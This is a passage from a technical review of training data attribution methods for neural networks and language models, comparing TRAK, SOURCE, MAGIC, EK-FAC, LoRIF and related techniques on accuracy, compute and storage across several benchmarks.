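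### Cheaper ensembles

Park and colleagues anticipated the problem of cost and tested two substitutes for independent, fully trained models. The first takes several checkpoints from the end of each training run. They kept the total at 100 checkpoints on CIFAR-10 and varied the number of runs:

| Independent runs | Checkpoints per run | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.350 |
| 6 | about 17 | 0.340 |
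| 5 | 20 | 0.329 |

Cutting the number of runs from 100 to 5 lowered the LDS by only 7%. This reduces only the training compute, since TRAK still has to compute and project every example's gradient at all 100 checkpoints. The test didn't include fewer than five runs, so it doesn't show how well checkpoints from a single run would do.

The second substitute is to stop training early. With 100 models and a projection dimension of 1,000, the LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.100 after one epoch (one pass through the training data), 0.204 after 5, 0.265 after 10, 0.293 after 15 and 0.308 after 25. Stopping after 10 epochs instead of 25 saves 60% of the training and keeps 86% of the LDS.

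In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) create the variation between models with less computation. Their first method uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units. Each random choice of units, or mask, turns one trained model into a slightly different one without further training. They tested this with TRAK on small classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-2, and on a transformer that generates piano music. On the classifiers, 5 trained models with dropout masks gave a higher LDS than 25 independent models without them. On the music model, a single trained model with masks scored higher than 10 independent ones.

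Masks reduce training but not gradient computation, because TRAK needs new gradients for every masked model. To avoid computing these, Deng and colleagues took the gradients from the original models and used the masked models only to compute Q, the factor of 1 − p for each training example, which requires only a forward pass. The LDS stayed about the same, and the time for computing scores fell by about half. This surprised them, since it means that much of the benefit comes from averaging the model's confidence rather than its gradients.

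The second method uses LoRA, a fine-tuning technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Deng and colleagues trained one music model for 10 epochs on all the data, then fine-tuned several LoRA versions for 10 more epochs, each on a random half of the data. One base model with three LoRA versions matched five independent models and needed 78% less training time, 61% less time to compute scores and 80% fewer stored parameters.

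These are large savings, but the experiments were small. Each training set had 5,000 examples, and the largest classifier had 4.8 million parameters. It is not yet known whether dropout masks or brief fine-tuning would produce enough variation in a large pretrained model.

### SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation extracts more information from a single training run, instead of averaging over many, by following an example's effect through every training step. Influence functions and TRAK compute gradients at the end of training and use formulas derived for a model that has reached an optimum.

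Suppose an example zᵢ gets slightly more weight. Whenever it appears in a batch, the extra weight shifts the parameters a little further along −∇L(zᵢ). Each later step multiplies that shift by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The sum of the resulting shifts is the change in the final parameters. This calculation doesn't require the model to have reached an optimum, but it does require the parameters from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) that no one had applied it exactly to a model with more than about 300,000 parameters.

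Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments. Within each segment, it assumes that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant and that their random fluctuations are independent from one step to the next. The effect of K steps then has a closed form. In a direction where the Hessian has eigenvalue σ, a shift from before the segment shrinks by a factor of exp(−ηKσ). For examples used within the segment, the method multiplies the average gradient by

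(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, ηK = 10. In a steep direction with σ = 1, the multiplier is almost exactly 1, the same as the 1/σ of an undamped influence function. In a flat direction with σ = 0.01, the multiplier is 9.5 rather than the 100 given by 1/σ, because 100 steps are too few for the parameters to reach the new optimum. Earlier shifts almost vanish in the steep direction but keep 90% of their size in the flat one.

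The multiplier is close to 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which gives 0.91 and 9.1 in the same two cases. SOURCE with one segment is therefore close to a damped influence function, with the damping determined by the learning rate and number of steps. Damping may improve attribution because it accounts for the limited length of training.

Bae and colleagues run SOURCE with three segments of two checkpoints each and approximate the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function at the final checkpoint. A faster version, which averages the parameters within each segment, takes about three times as much as the influence function. SOURCE could also use TRAK's random projections in place of EK-FAC, which would help when there are many queries.

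They compared the methods on a small network trained on about 6,000 FashionMNIST images, first with one training run and then with ten:

| Method | LDS, one run | LDS, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, faster version | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

SOURCE and EK-FAC remain the top two when scores are averaged over several trained models, but TRAK overtakes TracIn. TRAK's LDS more than triples, EK-FAC's rises by half, and TracIn's hardly changes. All the methods that gain much from averaging invert a curvature matrix, which can amplify the noise in a single model's gradients. TracIn doesn't invert one, so it has less of this noise to remove. This would also explain why using 100 models improved TracIn's score so little on CIFAR-2.

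TRAK's single-run score of 0.08 may be partly due to its settings. Bae and colleagues used no damping and a projection dimension of 4,096, which is large for 6,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues found that TRAK did poorly under similar conditions. But EK-FAC also had almost no damping, and it scored much higher.

On other regression, image, text and language-modeling tasks, SOURCE again had the highest LDS with one run. With ten runs, it had the highest on every task except CIFAR-10. Bae and colleagues also ran a removal test on CIFAR-10. For 100 correctly classified test images, they deleted the training images that each method scored highest and retrained. Deleting SOURCE's selections caused more misclassifications than deleting those of the other methods.

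The ranking changes more when training stops early. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels or target values in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. EK-FAC then scored below TracIn, while SOURCE still scored highest. SOURCE also did well on models trained on one dataset and then on another. TRAK and influence functions cannot separate the two stages, so Bae and colleagues applied them to the merged data. In most of these cases, SOURCE with one run beat the other methods with ten.

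SOURCE needs checkpoints from throughout training, the learning rates and the number of steps. These aren't available for many published models, so TRAK or EK-FAC may be the better choice for them. SOURCE also assumes that the average gradient and Hessian are constant, which may fail during the pretraining of large transformers, where both can change drastically. Using more segments would help but would require more computation. The largest model in these experiments was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters.

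### How noise affects the LDS

The retrained models in an LDS test also vary with the random seed, and this lowers the scores of all methods. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured the effect with thousands of retrained models, including 12,000 on CIFAR-10 (300 subsets with 40 seeds each). For each dataset, they estimated a noise-to-signal ratio ν. This is the variance in a model's output due to the seed, divided by the variance due to the choice of training subset. If researchers train m models on each subset and average their outputs, then

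observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + ν/m)

The seeds are independent of the attribution scores, so the noise leaves the covariance between predictions and outputs unchanged. But it increases the variance of the outputs, which appears in the denominator of a correlation. Averaging over m models divides the extra variance by m. The formula applies to ordinary correlations, but the rank correlations in the LDS differed from these by at most about 0.02.

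The typical ratio was 3.43 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 on QNLI and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 would therefore get these scores:

| Models per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.385 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Within one experiment, retraining noise shrinks every method's score by about the same factor, so it should rarely change a ranking unless two methods have close scores. But it distorts comparisons between datasets. With 100 models, TRAK scored 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI, using five retrained models per subset. Reversing the formula to remove the noise gives roughly 0.54 and 0.60, so noise accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between the datasets.

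LDS values from different papers also can't be compared directly, because the papers average over different numbers of models per subset. On CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues used 20 and Park and colleagues used 5, so the same method would score about 20% higher in Bae and colleagues' paper. Deng and colleagues used only one, which lowers their LDS values further but doesn't invalidate their comparisons between different kinds of ensembles.

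Seed noise also makes single deletions a poor test for neural networks. When each subset omits only one training example, the choice of subset barely affects the output, but the seed affects it as much as before. Bae and colleagues saw the LDS of all methods drop sharply in this case. Influence functions predicted single deletions very well for linear models solved exactly, which have no seed noise.

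Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging it away. They train at least two models on each subset to estimate the seed variance, then subtract it from the variance of the outputs. With two models per subset, they could estimate the usual five-model LDS just as accurately using two to five times fewer retrainings. They also correct a smaller bias from using few subsets. When the true LDS is 0.5, their formula implies that this bias lowers the measured score by about 0.04 with 10 subsets and by less than 0.005 with 100.

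The same formula predicts how much a method gains from averaging its scores over several models, if ν is replaced by the noise-to-signal ratio of the attribution scores and m by the number of models. Fitting it to TRAK's LDS on CIFAR-2 with one model (0.096) and five models (0.203) gives a ratio of about 33, which would mean that nearly all the variation in single-model TRAK's predictions is noise. The fit is rough because TRAK averages Q separately, but it predicts an LDS of 0.48 with 100 models, close to the measured 0.516. It also suggests that TRAK would reach only about 0.56 even with unlimited models.

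Vary and colleagues used such forecasts for TRAK, EK-FAC, SOURCE and TracIn. Scores from two ensemble members were usually enough to predict the noise-corrected LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008. The exception was single-model TRAK on CIFAR-10, whose scores were so noisy that the forecast needed five members.

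## How the methods perform on language models

On at least one language model, TRAK and EK-FAC predicted the results of retraining no better than chance. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B with LoRA on about 300,000 instruction examples, then repeated the fine-tuning without random 1% subsets of the data and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. Their method, MAGIC, reached an LDS of 0.97 on the same test. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-9, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods about 0.25.

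### Exact influence functions

MAGIC is unrolled differentiation without SOURCE's approximations. It gives every training example a weight, 1 to include it and 0 to leave it out. If the initialization and data order stay fixed, the final model depends only on these weights, and MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to each of them.

MAGIC works backward through training, starting from the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. At each step, it loads the model and optimizer state, computes how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query's loss through that step, and carries the gradient back to the previous state. An example's influence is the sum of its contributions over all steps. Saving the states from all T training steps would take too much space, so the algorithm keeps about log T of them at a time and recomputes the others,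 which adds about T log T training steps.

MAGIC, TRAK and EK-FAC all predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the examples' individual scores. MAGIC's predictions are near-perfect when only 1% of the data is removed, so additivity does not explain the other methods' lower accuracy at that size. Additivity matters more for larger removals, and MAGIC's LDS declines as the share removed rises to 20%.

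The remaining gap could come from the approximations in TRAK and EK-FAC, which replace the training run with a formula evaluated at its end point, or from a difference in what is being predicted. The usual LDS test averages over retrained models with different seeds, but Ilyas and Engstrom use one fixed seed and predict how that run would have changed. Their correct answer includes effects specific to that seed, which the usual test treats as noise, so even a perfect prediction of average behavior could score below 1. They don't separate these two sources, and they don't report TRAK's projection dimension or number of models, both of which strongly affect its accuracy.

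Small removals would be hard to test without a fixed seed. If the effects of examples add up, the variance they cause in the output is proportional to the share removed times the share kept. This product is 0.25 for random halves and 0.0099 for 1% removals, about 25 times less. On CIFAR-10, the noise-to-signal ratio would rise from 3.43 for random halves to about 87 for 1% removals. With one newly seeded model per subset, a perfect method would score about 0.11.

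MAGIC must go back through the training run for every query, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, that is about 15 minutes on an A100. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single query, but further queries add little time. MAGIC's speed advantage therefore disappears between 20 and 100 queries.

MAGIC also needs a smooth training procedure, one in which a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, so for the language models, Ilyas and Engstrom added a small constant under the square root in the Adam optimizer. Another workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, but MAGIC then can't score the data used in those steps.

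### GPT-2 under two protocols

In *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated Ilyas and Engstrom's experiment on GPT-2 and WikiText with 400 retrained models and 50 queries. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE 0.387 and EK-FAC 0.257. TrackStar, which compares projected gradients after correcting for curvature and scaling them to unit length, scored 0.184. They did not test TRAK.

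EK-FAC did much better on GPT-2 in the experiments of Vary and colleagues, with an LDS of 0.464 rather than 0.257. They removed half the data, averaged the outputs over five seeds and averaged EK-FAC's scores over ten models. They also fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.00003, while Ilyas and Engstrom's peaked at 0.0008, about 27 times higher. A higher learning rate moves the parameters further, which probably makes a formula based only on the final model less accurate. The difference between the two scores thus reflects the training procedure as well as the test.

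Quirke and colleagues recommend the method closest to exact unrolling that the user has the compute to run. But MAGIC, like SOURCE, requires access to the training run. Developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final weights, so users of these models can apply MAGIC only to their own fine-tuning. EK-FAC and TrackStar are better suited to large numbers of queries.

Quirke and colleagues also tried MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset of hazardous knowledge, and scored each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

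### Fact tracing and removal

Fact tracing requires a method to rank the texts that state a fact above all others. Park and colleagues tested TRAK on FTRACE-TREX, a set of about 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples labeled with the facts they state. They measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the first correct example. TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn scored 0.09. BM25, a keyword search method that does not use the model, scored 0.77.

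The order reversed when they deleted each method's top examples and retrained the model. Removing TRAK's selection lowered accuracy on the chosen facts by 34%, while removing BM25's lowered it by only 10%. BM25 finds texts that state a fact, but the model's answer may not depend on those texts. When Yu and colleagues later removed every labeled source for 50 facts, accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 percentage points. Fact tracing is therefore a reasonable test of whether a method can find sources, but a poor substitute for measuring causal influence.

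Retrieval results also conflict between benchmarks. BM25 beats influence functions on FTRACE-TREX but trails them on DATE-LM, a 2026 benchmark by Jiao and colleagues for attribution on large language models. Yu and colleagues point out that these benchmarks differ in their texts, queries and tasks, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. They built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary these properties separately.

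### Repeated facts and distractors in CATT

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. In the main task, each fact states that an invented function always returns the same invented value. The documents are about 140 words long and present the fact in different formats, such as a tutorial or a test suite. The queries use a phrase that none of these documents contains, such as "The output of f2(67) is". When a fact has N documents, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N.

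For 50 facts, the results were:

| Documents per fact | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, k = 4,000 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, k = 126,976 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK loses nearly all its recall with k = 4,000 but still outperforms EK-FAC with the larger projection. Much of the drop is therefore due to the projection dimension. Even the smaller k exceeds the rank of the curvature matrix, because there are at most 2,500 documents, so the loss may come from the error that Hu and colleagues found for queries outside the training set, which shrinks as k grows. Yu and colleagues also computed TRAK's scores from one model at a time, without the averaging across models that greatly improves its results elsewhere.

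As with duplicate images, deleting one of 50 documents that teach the same fact hardly matters, so a causal method should show some decline as the number of documents per fact (N) grows. The comparison also changes how often the model trains on each document. Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps, so the model trained on each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only 4 times when there were 50.

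In a second task, the model learns to send an object to one of two queues, depending on one of the object's properties. TRAK's recall was at most 0.03 with k = 4,000 and at most 0.11 with the larger projection. EK-FAC's recall was at most 0.32, while BM25 again scored 1.00. Both tasks are easy for BM25 because the function names and property words link each query to its documents.

Yu and colleagues then added distractors to the function task. Each distractor is one line that copies the query's wording and ends in the correct value but concerns a different function. TRAK's recall fell to 0.01 or less for every N and both projection dimensions, and EK-FAC's fell to between 0.01 and 0.18.

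TRAK's failure here comes largely from Q, which weights each document by one minus the average probability of its tokens. The model had nearly memorized the real documents, so they got weights of 0.007 to 0.009. The distractors, which it predicted less well, got 0.17 to 0.20, about 20 to 30 times as much. Without Q and with one document per fact, TRAK's recall rose to 0.85 for the smaller k and 0.94 for the larger. Q is not the only problem, though, because recall without it stayed below 0.05 with 50 documents per fact.

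### Log-odds gradients for each token

The cross-entropy loss has a similar effect on individual tokens, because its gradient contains the same factor of 1 − p. After fine-tuning, the model often assigns high probability to the words that state a fact, so their gradients nearly vanish. The remaining words, which may have nothing to do with the fact, then dominate the document's score.

Yu and colleagues make two changes. They use log-odds gradients for every token of a training document, and they average only the ten highest token scores. TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, so for TRAK the first change only requires dropping Q. The second isn't possible with TRAK's dense projection, which doesn't give separate scores for each token.

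With distractors and 50 documents per fact, the plain inner product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Selecting the top ten tokens alone raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. With both changes, EK-FAC's average recall was 1.00 on the function task, with or without distractors, and rose from 0.19 to 0.55 on the queue task. Without distractors, dropping Q raised TRAK's average recall with k = 4,000 only from 0.36 to 0.37. A version of TRAK with LoGra's layer-by-layer projection does allow token selection, and its average recall rose from 0.62 to 0.87.

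Dropping Q can be reasonable because TRAK also drops R, and the two omissions can nearly cancel. In TRAK's derivation, Q converts log-odds gradients into gradients of the training loss, and R, with entries p(1 − p), belongs inside the inverse. If k is at least the number of documents, their projected gradients are linearly independent, and there is no damping, then keeping both factors multiplies each document's score by (1 − p) / (p(1 − p)) = 1/p. This is close to 1 for well-learned documents, so dropping both factors is a better approximation than dropping only R. This argument fits most of the function task, but it doesn't apply to FTRACE-TREX, where the examples far outnumber the projected dimensions.

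Log-odds gradients nevertheless helped there too. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters, and chose 50 facts that it had learned. For each method, they removed 11,522 examples and retrained the model with eight seeds. The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points, compared with models retrained on all the data:

| Method | Original score | Log-odds without Q | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
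|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| Gradient inner product | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| BM25 | 15 | – | – |

TRAK without Q is close to EK-FAC with log-odds gradients, given standard errors of 2 to 4 points. The comparison also slightly favors EK-FAC, because Yu and colleagues tuned its damping on 200 other facts but used a fixed, very small damping value for TRAK.

Some of the improvement comes from examples that teach a type of answer, such as how to complete a sentence about a birthplace, rather than a particular fact. Accuracy on other facts of the same types fell by 12 points for TRAK without Q and by 14 to 15 points for EK-FAC with log-odds gradients. Accuracy on facts of other types changed by at most 4 points.

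### Why TRAK's removal effect fell from 34% to 8%

Yu and colleagues used the same dataset as Park and colleagues, but their original version of TRAK had a much smaller effect. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because Park and colleagues counted every wrong answer after retraining as an effect of the removal. Retraining changes some answers even when no data is removed. When Yu and colleagues retrained their models on all the data with new seeds, the models got only 86% of the chosen facts right.

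In 2023, the model still got 90% right without the training examples that BM25 selected. The baseline therefore probably accounts for at most 10 points of the 26-point difference between the two results.

The number of models probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. Park and colleagues averaged over ten models trained on random subsets, while Yu and colleagues used one model, with k = 4,000. On CIFAR-2, going from one model to five doubled TRAK's LDS.

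The number of removed examples probably matters less. Park and colleagues removed the top 500 for each fact, which gives a different total for each method. Yu and colleagues tried totals of 2,000, 5,000 and 11,522, and removing the examples selected by the original TRAK score lowered accuracy by 9, 10 and 8 points, respectively. They also excluded the marker tokens around each answer from the loss. They did not test these changes separately, so the exact contribution of each is unknown.

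### Larger models

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scaled several gradient methods to 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors. The library stores a layer's gradient either in full or as its input and output factors, whichever needs less computation. Both forms are exact, so this saves time without lowering accuracy.

Storage remains a problem for methods that save projected gradients. A larger projection makes LoGra more accurate but takes more disk space, and reading the saved gradients takes up most of the query time. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each saved gradient further. A projected gradient for one layer is a matrix, which LoRIF approximates by the product of two thin matrices. At the strongest compression, a 128 × 128 matrix with 16,384 entries becomes two vectors with 256 entries in total. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of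 the curvature matrix and uses the damping constant alone for the rest.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 and WikiText-103, using 487 queries:

| Method | LDS | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, large | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar, large | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
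| LoGra, medium | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, medium | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Gradient inner product | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |

EK-FAC is the most accurate but has to recompute the training gradients. LoRIF's main advantage is at medium size, where it nearly matches LoGra with about a ninth of the storage. The comparison doesn't include TRAK.

Li and colleagues could not retrain their larger models often enough to measure the LDS. Instead, they trained each model for one more step on the highest-scoring examples and measured how much the probability of the query's answer rose. On OLMo-3-7B, the rise was 0.99% for LoRIF, 0.55% for LoGra and 0.41% for the gradient inner product. On Apertus-70B, it was 0.39% for LoRIF and 0.18% for LoGra.

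This test, like TracIn, measures the effect of training steps rather than the effect of retraining. That may be why the gradient inner product scores so close to LoGra on OLMo-3-7B, even though its LDS on GPT-2 is less than a fifth of LoGra's.
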